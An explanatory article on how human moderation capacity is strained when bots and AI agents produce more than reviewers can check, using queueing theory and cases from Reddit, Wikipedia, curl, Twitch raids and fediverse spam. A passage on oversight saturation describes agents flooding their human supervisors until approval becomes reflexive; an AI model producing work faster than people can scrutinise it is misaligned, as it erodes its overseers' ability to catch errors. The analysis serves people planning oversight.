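# Moderation Capacity When Automated Agents Outpace Human Moderators

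## What is moderation capacity, and why do automated agents strain it?

Moderation capacity is the number of actions that an online community's moderators can check properly in a given time. The idea applies to any shared space, meaning an online place where many accounts act on common material under common rules, such as a forum, wiki, chat server, code repository or archive of research papers. A moderator is anyone there with the power to review and undo what others do. Wikis call some of these people administrators or patrollers, software projects call them maintainers, and very often they are volunteers. An action is one thing an account does that may need review, such as a post, edit, message, vote or proposed code change.

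Moderation capacity is the hours of attention available divided by the time each case takes. Suppose ten volunteers each give five hours a week and an average case takes three minutes. They can check 1,000 actions a week. If members produce 800 that need checking, the team keeps up. If a program then adds 500 more, the backlog (the actions waiting for review) grows by 300 every week until something changes. Waits lengthen well before the workload reaches capacity, as queueing theory explains.

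### From posting to appeal

On Reddit, volunteers run topic forums called subreddits, where a member's comment normally appears at once. A rule-based program called AutoModerator compares the comment with patterns that the forum's moderators have chosen, while Reddit's own spam filter runs alongside. If either finds a match, it can hide or flag the comment. If neither does, the comment stays up until a reader reports it. Northeastern University's *Content Moderation Techniques* points out that many people have already seen it by then. Hidden and reported items go into one list, the moderation queue. A moderator approves or removes each item and may also lock the thread or ban the author. The author may then appeal.

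The time needed for one moderation decision varies widely. *Think about it like you're a firefighter* (Bajpai and Chandrasekharan, 2025) surveyed 110 Reddit moderators about the queue. One usually had fewer than 150 items waiting and cleared them in under ten minutes, or about four seconds each. Yet over 84% of respondents said they at least sometimes leave the queue to find context. They read the surrounding thread, look up the author's history or ask a colleague, and one moderator of a book forum searches the web to check whether a cover belongs to a real book. The number of waiting items is therefore a poor measure of the work they require. Adding moderators also increases capacity by less than the hours they work, because two people sometimes handle the same item without knowing it. Nearly three-quarters of respondents had experienced this, most of them rarely but some on large teams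 often.

Filters do some of the moderation. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, wrote in 2026 that automated moderation, which platforms expanded hurriedly during the pandemic, has become a permanent part of how they govern speech. But on Reddit, moderators can see what a filter has hidden only in the queue, so someone still has to check there for acceptable posts that the filter caught by mistake (false positives).

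Appeals require some decisions to be reviewed a second time. Courthouse News reported that Appeals Centre Europe, a Dublin body that hears disputes over platforms' decisions under EU law, received more than 24,000 complaints between April 2025 and March 2026. Over 12,000 qualified for review, and the monthly number of eligible cases rose ninefold over the year. Since EFF and others want human moderators to decide appeals, automation can save the least labour at this step.

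### Review before and after publication

The comment on Reddit appeared publicly before a moderator reviewed it, if one ever did. Researchers call this postpublication moderation. Under prepublication moderation, a contribution is not public until somebody approves it.

*The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation* (Tran, Champion and colleagues, 2022) studied 17 language editions of Wikipedia that had switched on FlaggedRevs, a system that queues edits by newcomers and people without accounts while readers still see the last approved version of the article. German Wikipedia exempts editors automatically once they have made 300 edits, at least 30 of them with comments. The study compared the twelve months before the switch with the twelve months after. The number of bad edits visible to the public fell sharply. For people without accounts, the monthly number dropped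 immediately by 1.78 standard deviations. The study found little evidence that the incoming edits got better, although its data could have missed a modest improvement. Reviewers therefore had about as much to reject as before.

The two arrangements fail differently when reviewers fall behind. Under prepublication review, good material waits along with the bad. Tran and colleagues reported that German Wikipedia had 19,994 people with review rights and a median delay of two hours for edits by users without accounts. Russian Wikipedia had about an eighth as many reviewers, 2,422, and a median delay of more than 13 days, which is more than 150 times as long. The same software can therefore produce either a tolerable wait or a very long one. The comparison doesn't show how much adding reviewers would shorten the wait, because the two editions surely differ in other ways too, including how many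 edits arrive and how active the reviewers are.

Under postpublication review, posts appear immediately, and harmful ones stay visible until a moderator reaches them. A fraudulent link that stays up for 13 days has probably already deceived people. A backlog therefore affects readers, whereas under prepublication review it delays contributors. Reddit uses both methods, so when a moderation team there falls behind, hidden posts wait for a decision while reported ones stay visible.

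Paper archives mostly screen submissions before posting them. arXiv, the largest archive in physics and computing, tells authors in *Availability of submissions* that moderation "may result in delays". An archive that cannot review any faster can still limit what it takes in. In November 2025, SocArXiv, a smaller archive for the social sciences, stopped taking most papers about AI models and the future of AI for about three months. Cohen (2026), its director, explained that the pause was meant to ease pressure on moderators, encourage authors to go elsewhere and leave time for writing a policy.

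### What an action costs each side

Before text generators, the effort of writing limited how many posts moderators had to review. Someone who wanted to post a long answer about the Hanseatic League had to know something about it or spend an evening reading, and a moderator could judge the result in a few minutes. Spammers could post more by repeating the same text, but this made them easier to catch.

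Software maintainers have described the change most precisely. Outsiders usually contribute code through a pull request, a proposed change that a maintainer must accept or decline. When Ghostty, an open-source terminal program, introduced its AI policy, an accompanying note said that programming with agents had "eliminated the natural effort-based backpressure" that used to limit low-effort contributions (quoted in *What Will Replace Pull Requests?*, 2026). *Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable* (2026) defines the general problem as an asymmetry that arises when the effort needed to produce another contribution falls faster than the effort needed to assess it.

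On that definition review can get cheaper and the problem can still get worse. Take a change that a person needs two hours to write and a maintainer twenty minutes to check. Six minutes of a contributor's time go with each minute of a reviewer's. Now let an agent write the change in one minute, and let better tools halve the checking to ten. Each minute on the producing side now creates ten minutes of human work. The balance has moved sixtyfold against the reviewer, who meanwhile works twice as fast. (The figures are invented, but the direction does not depend on them.)

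Checking submissions is hard to speed up, partly because someone has to read them. Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman (2023), in *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing*, interviewed fifteen Reddit moderators whose forums restrict AI content. One, from the history forum AskHistorians, said that such text is quick to post and "a lot slower for people to assess", since a moderator has to read it all the way through. Length makes this worse. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer tool curl, complains in *ignore the slop* that every security report now runs to hundreds of lines and often repeats itself.

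Fluent text also hides clues that reviewers used to rely on. A maintainer in *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (2026) recalled that a contributor's patch used to show what had confused its author, and said that language models now hide those gaps. Another had enjoyed correcting beginners' mistakes and now felt like unpaid help for robots. Volunteers in *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (2026) said that policing AI content went against the spirit of mutual aid that their communities began with. Neither work measures how many hours volunteers have withdrawn as a result, but moderation capacity that depends on goodwill can shrink while demand for it grows.

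Some agent contributions take moderators much more work than others. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) examined 33,707 pull requests by coding agents and found that 28.3% were merged instantly. The most demanding ones drew maintainers into rounds of subjective feedback, and the agents frequently abandoned them partway, so the maintainers got nothing for the time they had spent explaining what was wrong.

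The volume of contributions may not be maintainers' main complaint. Review capacity was the most common problem across all the documents in *What Will Replace Pull Requests?*, which included writing by software vendors as well as maintainers. But maintainers raised the norms of contributing in all nine of their documents, accountability in seven, and volume as such in none. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) connects review capacity to these other complaints in its summary of an analysis of 1,154 Reddit and Hacker News posts, which found that contributors keep the productivity gains while reviewers take on the work of validation.

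### Scripts, agents and the people behind them

A bot is an account run by a program. Some programs are fixed scripts that repeat what their author wrote, such as posting the same link, filling in the same template or reverting the same kind of edit. Many scripts are useful, including AutoModerator, and the bad ones tend to repeat themselves, so pattern filters can catch them. An AI agent is a program built on a large language model that chooses and carries out its own steps towards a goal someone has set. It can read a thread, write a reply that fits it and answer a moderator who asks what it is doing. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) notes that agents now open pull requests entirely on their own.

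Some people also post through an agent's account. The program holds the login, while a person dictates the message, approves a draft or just nudges the program in some direction. Other people paste a model's text into posts from their ordinary personal accounts.

The difference matters to moderators because the remedies differ. A moderator can stop a script by adding a new pattern to the filter, while a person may respond to an explanation. With an agent, the explanation has to get into the program's instructions or reach an operator who may not know what the agent posted. One moderator told Lloyd and colleagues in an interview that bots "obviously don't read rules", which was a fair description of the scripts of 2023. An AI agent can read the rules, but whether it follows them depends on its model and instructions.

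Moderators see only the text, the account's age and history, and the times of its posts, none of which shows whether a person or a program decided to post. The interviewees distinguished AI images, AI text and automated accounts, and some forums banned one while allowing another, but moderators used much of the same evidence to identify them. Stock phrases, a sudden change of style, a young account and a confident error all raised suspicion, though each can have an innocent explanation. Detection software helped little, and one moderator saw a tool flag every poem as AI. Account history can also mislead, because operators let programs comment for a while to build up karma, Reddit's reputation score, before using the account for its real purpose.

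Disclosure rules identify AI use only when contributors are honest about it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* summarises project policies on AI contributions, of which 78% allowed AI assistance and 51% required contributors to declare it. AI use is also often a matter of degree. Stenberg reports that all of the hundreds of security reports curl had received in recent months involved AI to some extent.

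AskHistorians shows how this changes moderators' daily work. Its moderators promise readers in-depth answers from people who know the subject, and they delete jokes, bare links and short replies. In 2023 Sarah Gilbert, a researcher who moderates there, told Vice's *Reddit Moderators Brace for a ChatGPT Spam Apocalypse* that AI posts were "pretty easy to spot" because they were shallow and often false. In *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now*, Gilbert (2026) writes that the team used to spend its time judging expertise, but "now we also evaluate humanity". They have to do this quickly, because Reddit's voting favours whatever appears first and a historian needs time to write. The moderators also remove members' public accusations that other members are machines, and hear appeals from people the team has misjudged. Because the forum permits some uses of AI, moderators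 who establish that a model contributed to an answer must still decide whether that use was allowed.

Gilbert credits volunteers with keeping Reddit at around 5% AI-generated content, while LinkedIn's share may be as high as 40%. The comparison is shaky because the two sites attract different people for different purposes, and any such estimate depends on telling machine text from human text, which moderators find hard. The first-hand account of moderation work is more convincing.

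### Floods without an attacker

A flood is any burst of actions larger than moderators can review at the time, whether or not anyone intends harm. Within a few months, the curl project faced a flood of junk reports and then a flood of better ones. The junk reports, many of them invented by AI, led the project to close its bug bounty, which paid for reports of security flaws, on 1 February 2026. By April, Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) declared the junk problem over. Reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate, and 15 to 16% of them described confirmed vulnerabilities, a share equal to or slightly higher than before AI. A larger share than before identified ordinary bugs. Maintainers of many other projects, including Firefox, Django and the Linux kernel, told him they saw the same trend.

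In *Daniel's week, May 18, 2026*, Stenberg (2026) mentioned that 18 reports had come in within 24 hours, on a public holiday. Two years earlier, that many reports took two months to arrive. *The pressure* (2026), which he published eight days later, put the average at more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate.

Valid reports take more work than invalid ones. A maintainer can close a report of an invented vulnerability after failing to reproduce it. When the vulnerability is real, Stenberg writes, the team must also assess its importance, write a patch, find out when the bug entered the code, and write a detailed public advisory, while corresponding throughout with the reporter and the rest of the security team. He was already working fifty-hour weeks before the reports multiplied. He welcomes the fixes because each one makes curl better, and he cannot in good conscience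 ignore the reports that lead to them. If the team doesn't handle reports about as fast as they arrive, he writes, "the backlog just grows".

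## What happens to a review queue when actions arrive faster than they can be checked?

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, has standard symbols for the two rates that Stenberg compares. The arrival rate, λ (lambda), is the number of actions needing review that arrive per minute, hour or day. If c reviewers are at work and each completes μ (mu) reviews in the same period, moderation capacity is cμ. Utilisation is the arrival rate divided by capacity, λ/(cμ), and measures the share of the reviewers' time that the work takes up.

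Ten moderators who each take 30 seconds to review a post can review 20 posts a minute. If 15 posts arrive each minute, utilisation is 75%, so the team is idle a quarter of the time.

### Little's law

Under Little's law, the average number of items in a system such as a queue equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average time an item stays there, or L = λW. *Little's Law* (Little and Graves, 2008) gives the example of a student who receives 50 messages a day that need a reply and has 150 unanswered on average. Dividing 150 by 50 gives an average response time of three days, without the need to time individual messages.

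Little's law follows from calculating the total time that all items spend in the system during one day in two ways. One is to add up each item's stay. The other is to count the items present at every moment and add those counts up over the day. The totals must agree, so the number of items times their average stay equals the length of the day times the average number present. Dividing both sides by the length of the day gives the law. Little and Graves show that it is exact even when arrivals are very uneven, provided that the period begins and ends with the system empty, as a supermarket's day does. It also holds for any number of reviewers and any order of review, as the textbook section *Some Important Relationships in Queueing Theory* explains.

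Moderators can apply Little's law to harmful posts alone. If a forum receives 40 scam links a day and removes them after an average of six hours, members can see about ten at any moment. Removing them after three hours would reduce that to about five.

### Why waits lengthen below full capacity

A reviewer with enough time for every post still falls behind now and then, because posts don't arrive evenly and nobody can save the idle minutes of a quiet spell for a busy one. The simplest model has one reviewer, posts that arrive at random and independently of one another, and review times that also vary at random, with many short reviews and a few long ones. A new post finds L others ahead of it on average. Each of them takes 1/μ to review, and then the post needs 1/μ of its own, so W = L/μ + 1/μ. Replacing L with λW and solving for W gives

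W = 1/(μ − λ).

The mean time in the system therefore depends on the gap between capacity and arrivals, and it rises steeply as the gap closes.

| Utilisation | Mean time in the system, in review times | The same, at 30 seconds a review | Average number of posts in the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1 minute | 1 |
| 90% | 10 | 5 minutes | 9 |
| 95% | 20 | 10 minutes | 19 |
| 99% | 100 | 50 minutes | 99 |

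When a reviewer working at 90% of capacity receives about 6% more posts, the average time from a post's arrival to the end of its review doubles. Another 4% increase in posts multiplies that longer time by five.

The one-reviewer model suits large platforms because, as Lee, Namkoong and Zeng (2024) explain in *Design and Scheduling of an AI-based Queueing System*, they typically assign posts to reviewers at random to spread the mental strain fairly, which gives each reviewer a separate queue. Volunteers on a forum more often work from one shared list. Sharing is more efficient, since no post waits behind a slow review while another moderator has nothing to do. The mean time still rises steeply, but at higher utilisation than with one reviewer. With ten people on one list, it is 1.7 review times at 90% utilisation and about 11 at 99%.

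### Overload and recovery

Once arrivals exceed capacity, the wait no longer settles around an average. The backlog grows at a rate of λ − cμ, and a post's wait depends on how long the overload has lasted. Suppose the ten moderators receive 25 posts a minute for eight hours. They fall behind by five a minute, so the backlog reaches 2,400, and a post that joins the end of it waits two hours. When arrivals drop back to 15 a minute, the team needs another eight hours to catch up.

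A flood can also arrive all at once. Suppose 5,000 posts land in the queue at the same moment, while ordinary posts keep coming at 15 a minute. The team can review 20 posts a minute, which leaves only five reviews a minute for reducing the backlog. Recovery therefore takes 1,000 minutes, or nearly 17 hours, with all ten moderators working throughout. If no ordinary posts were arriving, it would take 250 minutes, or about four hours.

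In general, the recovery time is the backlog divided by cμ − λ, so a team that is busier before a flood takes longer to recover from it. At 90% utilisation the ten moderators would need about 42 hours to clear the 5,000 posts, and at 95% about 83. Cutting staff because a quarter of the team's time goes unused would reduce the spare capacity the team needs to recover from floods.

Most of the people whose posts are delayed played no part in the flood. A post on the shared list normally waits about four seconds for a free moderator. If the team reviews posts in order of arrival, one that arrives just after the flood waits more than four hours. Over the 1,000 minutes, the team reviews 20,000 posts, 15,000 of them ordinary, and the backlog falls steadily from 5,000 to zero, averaging 2,500. Little's law gives a mean wait of 125 minutes. Reviewing posts in a different order could remove most of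 this delay for ordinary posts, but the team would still need the full 1,000 minutes to clear the backlog.

### Reviewing the account instead of the posts

If a single account sent all 5,000 posts, one moderator can review the account instead of each post, then remove everything it posted with one command. Meanwhile, the other nine moderators clear 18 posts a minute, more than the 15 that arrive, so no backlog of ordinary posts forms. If the review takes five minutes, the queue recovers in that time instead of nearly 17 hours.

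Checking accounts instead of individual posts saves less work as the operator spreads the posts over more accounts. An account check takes five minutes, ten times as long as a post review, so it saves work only if the account has sent more than ten posts.

| Accounts behind the 5,000 posts | Posts per account | Moderators' time, reviewing accounts | Time until the flood is cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
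| 1 | 5,000 | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 100 | 50 | 8 hours 20 minutes | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| 500 | 10 | 41 hours 40 minutes | 16 hours 40 minutes |
| 5,000 | 1 | 417 hours | about 7 days |

An operator can therefore remove the advantage entirely by running enough Sybil accounts, which are accounts that one person controls but that pass as separate participants. Moderators can regain some of the advantage if they find a feature the accounts share, such as an address or creation date, and judge the whole group in one decision.

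Mistakes also become larger when moderators judge a whole account instead of a single post. A wrong decision about a wiki bot, for example, might undo 5,000 good repairs to broken links. A moderator can read ten posts in five minutes, but if a quarter of an account's posts were acceptable, a random sample of ten would still be all spam about 6% of the time. Ten posts are usually enough to identify a script, but they are weaker evidence about an AI agent, whose posts vary more. Moderators who act on an AI agent's account should therefore keep the removed posts recoverable.

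*QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes how Facebook can split a user's report about a whole page into several review tasks, each for one post on that page. This presumably lets reviewers keep the acceptable posts, but it requires more reviews. Two users who flag the same post at different times also create two tasks, so the number of tasks can rise faster than the number of posts.

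### Where real queues depart from the formulas

The formulas above assume that the average rates of arrival and review are steady. Makhijani and colleagues report that at Facebook neither rate stayed constant and capacity did not match demand. They concluded that they could not use the standard equations to precisely estimate the company's queues. The equations still show whether a change makes the queue longer or shorter, and simple adjustments show how much some of the violated assumptions matter.

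Bursts lengthen waits even when the average load is modest. If one reviewer is busy half the time and posts arrive singly at random, the reviewer finishes each post an average of two review times after it arrives. If the same number of posts arrive in batches of ten at random times, the average rises to 11 review times. Even an idle reviewer can start on only one of the ten, and the rest must wait. An AI agent that posts in ten threads within a few seconds therefore causes more delay than ten people who post the same amount over an hour.

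Appeals return decided cases to the queue. Suppose 10% of decisions are appealed and each appeal takes as long as the first review. The ten moderators still complete 20 reviews a minute, but only 18 of those settle a case permanently. With 15 new posts arriving each minute, the backlog of 5,000 posts shrinks by three a minute and takes about 28 hours to clear. If 25% of decisions are appealed, the team settles only 15 cases a minute and never catches up. Hurried decisions that provoke more appeals can therefore prolong an overload. Some cases also return without an appeal. Facebook's reviewers, for example, may pause a video that needs repeated monitoring, and the system reopens the task later.

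The number of moderators changes too. If two of the ten leave, spare capacity falls from five posts a minute to one, and recovery takes five times as long. If a third leaves, the remaining seven can clear only 14 posts a minute, and the backlog grows even when arrivals are normal.

Moderators can also speed up by checking less. If 25 posts arrive each minute, the ten could keep the queue from growing by spending 24 seconds on each post instead of 30, but their decisions would get worse. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term oversight saturation for the point at which agents produce more than people can properly scrutinise. It warns that repeated approval requests can make review reflexive, and that this can go unnoticed long before any particular failure gets through. A forum that tracks only the length of its queue would miss this decline. Recording the time spent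 per decision and rechecking a random sample would give it a better chance of noticing.

Finally, the harm caused by a delay depends on how many people see the post in the meantime. A scam link that reaches 10,000 people in an hour does more damage than one that reaches ten. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) models a harmful post as adding to the damage in every period it stays visible, until people stop viewing it. Reviewing it after that prevents no harm. Suppose posts on the forum with ten moderators get nearly all their views within two hours. If the team reviews the 5,000-post flood in order of arrival, it will reach every ordinary post from the next eight hours or so only after the audience has gone, so it will prevent almost no harm despite working at full speed.

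Large platforms avoid some of this by choosing which posts reach human reviewers. Lykouris and Weng cite Facebook's figures for the spring of 2023: 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts for each reviewer. Platforms commonly use a classifier, a program that estimates how likely a post is to break the rules, and send its uncertain cases to people. Fixed cut-offs send reviewers too many cases at busy times, when cases wait too long, and too few at quiet times, when reviewers could correct more of the classifier's errors. Lykouris and Weng propose admitting a post only if the expected harm of relying on the classifier outweighs the delay that one more case would cause. In their numerical simulations, this did substantially better than rules that ignored the length of the queue.

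### How Facebook simulates its queues

QUEST is a simulator that Facebook built to plan its human review. Staffing changes take a long time to arrange and are hard to reverse. Testing a change on part of the workforce gives misleading results, because the same people work on several queues and a change to one queue affects others. The simulator lets planners replay past work under different arrangements.

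The simulation uses records of past review tasks, including how long each took, how it moved between queues and how many views the content received while it waited. Planners add the times when reviewers logged in and out, and each reviewer's skills, such as languages. Each queue holds similar tasks, such as suspected hate speech from one region. When a simulated reviewer becomes free, the program picks the highest-priority task from the queues that person has the skills to handle. If no available reviewer can handle a task, it moves to another queue. The program pauses reviewers when their shifts end. A team with plenty of spare time overall can still have a growing backlog in Portuguese, which this kind of simulation would reveal but the total capacity cμ would not.

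Planners resample past records to test a larger load or a smaller workforce. They can also add a block of artificial tasks, such as 200 hours of extra work, and watch how the queue changes.

In one planning example, Facebook considered moving a queue from reviewers in India and the Philippines to a site in Texas. The Texas reviewers had 1,660 hours available, and the move would have raised their work from 1,601 hours to 1,653, or about 3%, and their utilisation from 96.4% to 99.6%. In the simulation, the average time from a task's arrival to its decision rose from 189 seconds to 1,343, about seven times as long. The one-reviewer formula predicts about eight times as long, because the spare time fell from 59 hours to seven. The formula therefore seems to be a decent rough guide even for a system far more complicated than a single reviewer.

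Makhijani and colleagues applied QUEST to three other decisions: which of the classifiers' judgments people should double-check, how to order tasks within a queue, and how to divide reviewers among 51 queues in one market. The charts use simulated data, and the company hid the vertical scales to protect sensitive information. The paper doesn't compare any forecast with what happened after a real staffing change, so outsiders can't easily judge how accurate the forecasts are.

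### How many agents can one person supervise?

People who run AI agents face a queueing problem of their own, since several agents may need the same person at once. Researchers in human-robot interaction studied this problem two decades ago. They used the term fan-out for the number of robots that one person can operate effectively at the same time. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, start from neglect time, which is how long a robot can work without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. The other quantity is interaction time, which a person needs to bring the robot back to an acceptable level. Then

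fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time.

Suppose a coding agent works alone for 27 minutes and then needs three minutes of instruction. Each agent uses a tenth of the supervisor's time, so the fan-out is 30/3, or ten agents, which brings the supervisor to 100% utilisation. This works only if each agent needs help exactly when the supervisor has finished with another. If the agents need help at random moments, a standard queueing calculation gives an average wait of about six minutes for three minutes of attention.

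A practical limit is lower. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which people who were busy more than 70% of the time performed significantly worse. For the coding agents, a 70% limit would mean seven instead of ten. Simulations by Whetten, Goodrich and Guo also suggest that operators who share supervision of several robots may be more effective below their maximum capacity.

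Cummings and Mitchell revised the formula by adding the robots' waiting time to the interaction time, and tested the effect with 12 people who each supervised four simulated drones. Including the waits lowered the predicted limit by 36% to 67%, depending on how much help the software gave. Most of the waiting happened because the operator hadn't noticed that a drone needed attention. These waits averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds when the operator was busy with another drone. The limit fell by 36% even in the most automated version, in which the drones armed and fired unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. The percentages are rough because only three people used each version, but they suggest that a supervisor needs reliable alerts at least as much as spare time.

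Fan-out also depends heavily on the task. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, measured it in experiments with simulated robots searching mazes. Robots that could plan a route around nearby obstacles had a fan-out of 5.11 in a crowded maze and 9.09 in a more open one. Tripling the speed of the simplest robots cut their fan-out from 2.54 to 0.89, because they ran into the next obstacle sooner. The same could happen with AI agents. A faster model reaches its next question or mistake sooner, so one person may be able to supervise fewer copies of it unless it also becomes more reliable.

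The time a robot can run alone can differ from the time people will leave it alone. Olsen and Wood found that neglect times measured in advance were too high, partly because users distrusted the robots and stepped in early. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) separates the time a robot can manage by itself from the time a person thinks it can. In that study, the two most common fan-out models both overestimated how many robots people could handle. Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, include the time an operator spends choosing the next robot in their measures of how well the operator divides attention. Their analysis covers identical robots on independent tasks, whereas agents in a shared space often edit the same page or answer one another. One agent's error can therefore spread into the work of several others before the supervisor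 returns.

Better design can reduce how often agents need help. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model agents that lack information and share one person who can supply it. An agent may search past records, ask the person, or carry on with work that doesn't depend on the answer, and it can withdraw its question if a search succeeds first. Which question the person should answer first depends on all the questions waiting, so ranking each agent's need separately does not give the best result. Across 864 artificial cases, a method that estimates how much the tasks in each pair delay each other lowered total costs by 18% to 31% on average compared with three common rules for when to ask. However, the model assumes that the person's answers are always right and that agents know what they are missing, whereas an agent that breaks a forum's rules without realising it would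 not know to ask.

Fan-out can help an operator decide how many agents to run, but it doesn't limit how much moderators receive. Suppose 200 members of a forum each run ten agents, and each agent posts once every half hour. Even if every member supervised their own agents adequately, the forum would receive about 67 posts a minute, more than three times what its ten moderators can check.

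## What did raids and spam waves by scripted accounts do to moderators?

Simple scripts overwhelmed moderators well before AI agents were common. The programs behind the 2021 Twitch raids and the 2024 Mastodon spam did little more than open accounts and repeat a message.

### The Twitch hate raids of 2021

On the livestreaming site Twitch, viewers type comments in a chat beside the video. The streamer and a few volunteers moderate the chat in real time. Between July and October 2021, many streamers suffered hate raids, in which dozens of accounts suddenly filled the chat with abuse. The name comes from a friendly feature that lets streamers send their audience to another channel. *Hate Raids on Twitch* (Han, Seering and colleagues, 2023) found no direct evidence that the attacks misused this feature, although the law firm WSGR describes them that way.

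The researchers recorded the chat of 9,664 channels, each averaging at least 100 viewers, from 2 to 16 September 2021. To find raids among the 244.7 million messages, they started with a list of 1.3 million suspected bots that streamers had compiled and shared. Only 516 of those accounts had posted hateful raid messages in the recorded chats. The researchers then searched for other messages that were at least 95% the same, character by character, and repeated the search until they found nothing new. This added 1,067 accounts. They counted bot messages sent within two minutes of each other as one raid.

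The search found 60 raids on 57 channels. The median raid involved 32 bots and 36 messages, though one channel faced 222 bots. Most raids lasted less than 16 seconds. Raid messages were only one in every 83,000 recorded, and hardly anyone would have noticed the extra work if they had been spread evenly. But 36 messages in 16 seconds is more than two a second. Reddit's volunteers usually take about four seconds to clear an item, and at that speed nine moderators would have to work at once to keep up. A single moderator would finish more than two minutes after the last message arrived, when the live chat's audience would already have seen the messages.

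Judging accounts instead of messages hardly helped, because four-fifths of the bots posted only once in a raid. Blocking known bots in advance would also have missed most of them, because two-thirds of the raiding accounts that the researchers found were not on the shared list of 1.3 million names. Repeated text revealed those accounts. Volunteers kept updating the list, so a later version may have done better.

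Anti-Black racism appeared in 59 of the 60 raids, usually as threats of violence. Yet the raiders pasted similar text into very different channels, and most of the streamers they hit were white. They may have picked some targets by tag, a label streamers add to help viewers find them. Among raided channels, 9.6% had a Black or African American tag, compared with 0.2% of other channels. For LGBTQIA+ tags, the figures were 13.5% and 2.4%. These percentages are based on only a handful of raided channels, but targeting by tag is plausible because a script can search tags easily.

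Han and colleagues also interviewed seven streamers who were Black, LGBTQ+ or both, and some of them described far worse raids than any in the recorded chats. One said raiders attacked for about three and a half hours of a four-and-a-half-hour broadcast and kept returning for two weeks. Another spent whole nights running a tool that blocked 300,000 to 400,000 suspected bots at a time.

Some raiders used bots to follow channels as well as to chat. Streaming software commonly announces each new follower on screen. One interviewee had seen raiders put a streamer's home address in a username and then follow the channel repeatedly. Moderators could not stop this by deleting chat messages.

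Streamers and their volunteers had to respond first, mostly by hand. In WNYC's *Twitch Users Are Boycotting Over Attacks Targeting Black, Queer And Disabled People*, the streamer Eric Vice estimated that he had been raided 12 times. In his guide for others, he advised clearing the chat throughout a raid, then removing the bot followers with a third-party tool. Some streamers recruited loyal viewers as extra moderators, and others set up a "panic button" that locked the chat.

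Volunteers also quickly wrote better tools. On 14 August a developer called Sery asked Twitter users for examples of raid messages. About two months later, more than 55,000 channels were using the resulting program, Sery_Bot, which checks new chatters against shared blocklists. Twitch released its own version of the panic button in November 2022, more than a year after the raids began.

The raiders also adapted. Volunteers had been joining their planning groups on Discord, a chat service, to report them, so the raiders tightened their security.

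On 9 September 2021 Twitch sued two users it knew only by their screen names. PinkNews' *Twitch sues two trolls for ‘targeting Black and LGBT+ streamers’* (2021) reported the main allegations, which were that the pair could "generate thousands of bots in minutes" and that one of them was responsible for nearly 3,000 bot accounts. That is almost twice as many as Han and colleagues found in all their channels over two weeks. Twitch also alleged in the complaint, quoted in PC Gamer's *Twitch sues hate raiders*, that the two had evaded bans by opening new accounts and altering their code. These are Twitch's claims, but they fit the evidence from the chats, where most accounts looked disposable.

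It is unclear why the wave subsided, or by how much. In late September, Twitch (2021) began letting streamers require chatters to verify a phone number. The company also removed more than 15 million bots that year, according to Kotaku, and expected to remove more. One of the interviewed streamers couldn't tell whether raids had become rarer or people had grown tired of posting about them. In March 2022, streamers on another site organised a new wave of raids carried out by hand, which defences against bots would probably not have stopped.

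### The fediverse spam wave of February 2024

The fediverse is a network of thousands of independently run servers that exchange posts, so members of one can follow and mention members of others. Most active users are on servers that run Mastodon, a program that resembles Twitter. Each server has its own rules and moderators, who are mostly part-time volunteers (Spencer-Smith and Tomaz, 2025, *Labour pains*). When another server causes trouble, moderators can block it completely, or just silence it so that their members can still follow people there.

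In May 2023 spammers repeatedly opened accounts on mastodon.social, one of the biggest Mastodon servers. Sunny Garden Hub's *Spam Comes To The Fediverse* (2023) describes how they registered from hundreds of internet addresses so that administrators couldn't easily block them. KrebsOnSecurity (2023) reported that Renaud Chaput, a programmer who worked on Mastodon's servers, worried about what would happen if the spammers moved to servers with fewer staff.

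Nine months later a different group of spammers did use such servers. Fyra Labs' *Cyberbullying Gone Global* traces the first wave to a Japanese group, mostly of middle-school age, that wanted to discredit a rival by sending spam in its name. The investigators worked fast and warn that they may have made serious mistakes, but the method, which needed no new security flaw, is fairly clear. One script created accounts in bulk on unmonitored servers with open registration, where anyone can join without approval, and another made those accounts post continuously.

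Many servers were unmonitored. Smith (2024), in *Spammy Saturday*, blames the difficulty of maintenance, which requires an administrator to be comfortable with command-line tools and can take up a weekend if a database update goes wrong. The smallest servers usually have the least help. Abandoned servers don't necessarily shut down. Sunny Garden Hub's *The Sunny Gardener* (2024) points out that many of the unmonitored ones were on commercial hosting services, which kept them running and updated them automatically.

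Fediverse servers exchange posts, so when a server's administrator is absent, its spam appears in the notifications of people on other servers. Moderators there can hide the accounts that have already posted, but they can't stop the original server from registering more. Closing registration would have stopped the spam with little effort, but only the absent administrators could have done that.

Other administrators therefore did the work. One compiled a list of the 63 worst servers for others to silence and spent nine hours checking it by hand. The resulting notice, *To all Fedi Admins currently being hit with a spam wave*, says that hundreds of administrators had lost hours to the problem. It advises them to silence servers before blocking them, and to restore contact later, since some of the administrators responsible "may have just been asleep". A mistaken block can cut off everyone on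 a server. Hachyderm's *Crypto Spam Attacks on Fediverse* (2023) had taken a similar approach, with a public list of restricted servers that shrank as they recovered. In 2024 the large Japanese server Misskey.io went much further and accepted posts from other servers only when a member followed the author.

Smith cites a poll in which only 6% of about a thousand people had received any of the spam, but those who had, including Smith, were getting a lot of it. On Sunny Garden, a server with 517 active users, a few accounts received all of it. The administrator thanked them for their reports, which made it possible to block the sources.

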